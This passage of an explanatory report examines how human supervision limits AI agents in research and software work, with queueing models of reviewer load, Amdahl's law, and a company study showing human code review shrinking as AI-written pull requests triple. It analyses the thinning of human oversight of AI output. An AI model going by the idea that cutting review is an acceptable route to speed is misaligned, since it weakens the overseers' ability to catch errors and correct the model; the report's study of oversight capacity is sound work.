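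The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI's accuracy and the interface were the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
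|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does at a gate.

Most of the tasks were much simpler than research, though. About 85% of the results came from choices among fixed options, where the combination fell short by 0.27 standard deviations. Approving a command and picking a hypothesis from a list are choices of this kind, although in research the right answer is rarely known in advance. Only about 10% of the results came from open-ended work such as writing or making images. The combination did better by 0.19 standard deviations on that work, but this gain could be due to chance. The experiments measured accuracy,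 errors and quality, not time, and none of them involved an agent that worked on its own for days.

The comparison with the better of the two is also demanding, because a laboratory often doesn't know in advance which is better. Still, the pattern is a reason to distinguish between stages of research. Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled nearly all of the engineering alone but chose and tested their ideas badly. A scientist could probably improve the agents' choice of experiment, but correcting their code line by line might slow the work without improving the code.

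### How many runs can one person supervise?

Researchers who study the supervision of robots use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can serve. The same calculation works for agents. Suppose that a run works alone for 120 minutes and then needs a 20-minute review. One cycle takes 140 minutes, of which the person is needed for 20, so they can serve

(120 + 20) / 20 = 7 runs.

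If every stretch of work lasted exactly 120 minutes and every review exactly 20, seven runs could take turns with the reviewer without waiting. In practice, some reviews take longer than others, and several runs may need attention at once. The reviewer has no spare time to catch up, so the delay carries over to the next runs in line.

A simple model of a queue shows how quickly delays grow. If requests arrive at random and the length of a review varies randomly around an average of S minutes, the average wait before a review starts is

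S × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With 20-minute reviews, the average wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 80 minutes at 80% and 180 minutes at 90%. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has only six free minutes an hour in which to clear a backlog.

This formula overstates the wait for a fixed group of agents, because an agent waiting for a review sends no new requests. The next table accounts for this, and assumes that work times vary randomly around 120 minutes and review times around 20 minutes.

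| Runs | Person's time spent reviewing | Average wait for a review | Reviews in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | none | 3.4 |
| 4 | 53% | 11 minutes | 12.7 |
| 7 | 81% | 32 minutes | 19.6 |
| 10 | 96% | 69 minutes | 23.0 |

With seven runs, the reviewer is busy 81% of the time and the average wait is 32 minutes, which is longer than the review itself. The simple formula gives 88 minutes for a reviewer that busy. Going from seven runs to ten adds 3.4 reviews a day, about as many as a single run would need by itself, but more than doubles the average wait.

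Four runs leave the person with about 3.8 hours of an eight-hour day for other work. If they needed ten minutes to get back into that work after each of 13 reviews, they would lose more than two of those hours. They could lose less time by reviewing several runs in one sitting, but the runs would then wait longer, which adds to the cost of each review in the formula for review intervals.

The model also assumes that the reviewer is always on duty. A run that reaches a gate at 7 p.m. may wait 14 hours until a reviewer arrives in the morning, which is far longer than any delay in the table. Scheduling the gate for the afternoon could save more time than reviewing faster.

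Shorter reviews raise the fan-out. At five minutes per review, one person could in theory supervise 25 runs instead of seven. This is a gain only if five minutes is enough to find the errors, and someone supervising 25 runs may have little chance to notice that it isn't.

### What happens when reviewers can't keep up?

Speeding up one part of a process increases the share of time spent on the rest, an effect described by Amdahl's law. Suppose a project has 80 hours of work that an agent can speed up and 20 hours of human review. If the agent does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours instead of 100, and review accounts for 71% of the total. Even an infinitely fast agent couldn't reduce the total below 20 hours. Halving the review time would reduce it from 28 hours to 18, so cutting back on review soon becomes the easiest way to go faster.

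According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. This observation is self-reported and concerns software, not scientific judgment.

The most detailed evidence of how an organisation responds comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which someone normally reviews before it is added to the main code. Ten months later, the company was close to the target.

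By then the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
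| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that went through without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. If both comparisons start from the same period, the number that went through without human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so nearly all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

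Control also slowed the work somewhat. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably didn't come from extra corrections. The records don't separate the time reviewers spent reading from the time the code spent waiting, or show how much later work the reviews saved. Towards the end of the study period, the company began to approve some changes automatically, so the measured delay is probably too small.

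Less human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and the researchers found no increase in bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. They warn that these measures can miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that is hard to maintain. A research group would have even less warning, because users may notice a failing program the same day, while a wrong result can stand for years before anyone tries to reproduce it.

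### What do AI developers report about their own research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported figures for work closer to research. By mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If its staff did nothing but supervise, they could give each hour of agent work about 19 minutes, or about five if supervision took a quarter of their day. Ievlev and colleagues' project used up to 15 minutes of attention per hour. OpenAI doesn't report how much time its staff actually spend on supervision, and some agent work, such as monitoring a training run, may need very little.

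Over six months, people also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks were successful. OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering, especially on complex tasks. But a five-word correction counts the same as an hour of rewriting in this figure, and failed tasks are left out, though some might have succeeded if somebody had stepped in.

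*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system of that name, measures how people and agents work together by the number of agent actions per human prompt. This shows how often people write to an agent, but not how long they read before they write. The project's staff also estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI, but these estimates don't measure how much supervision slowed the work. The staff mostly delegated carrying out and reporting on work, not deciding what to study.

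OpenAI's report also shows that delaying one project need not leave computers idle. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A laboratory with other experiments ready to run can therefore lose much less from a pause than the paused project does. However, these figures don't show whether the experiments researchers moved forward were as valuable as the ones they delayed.
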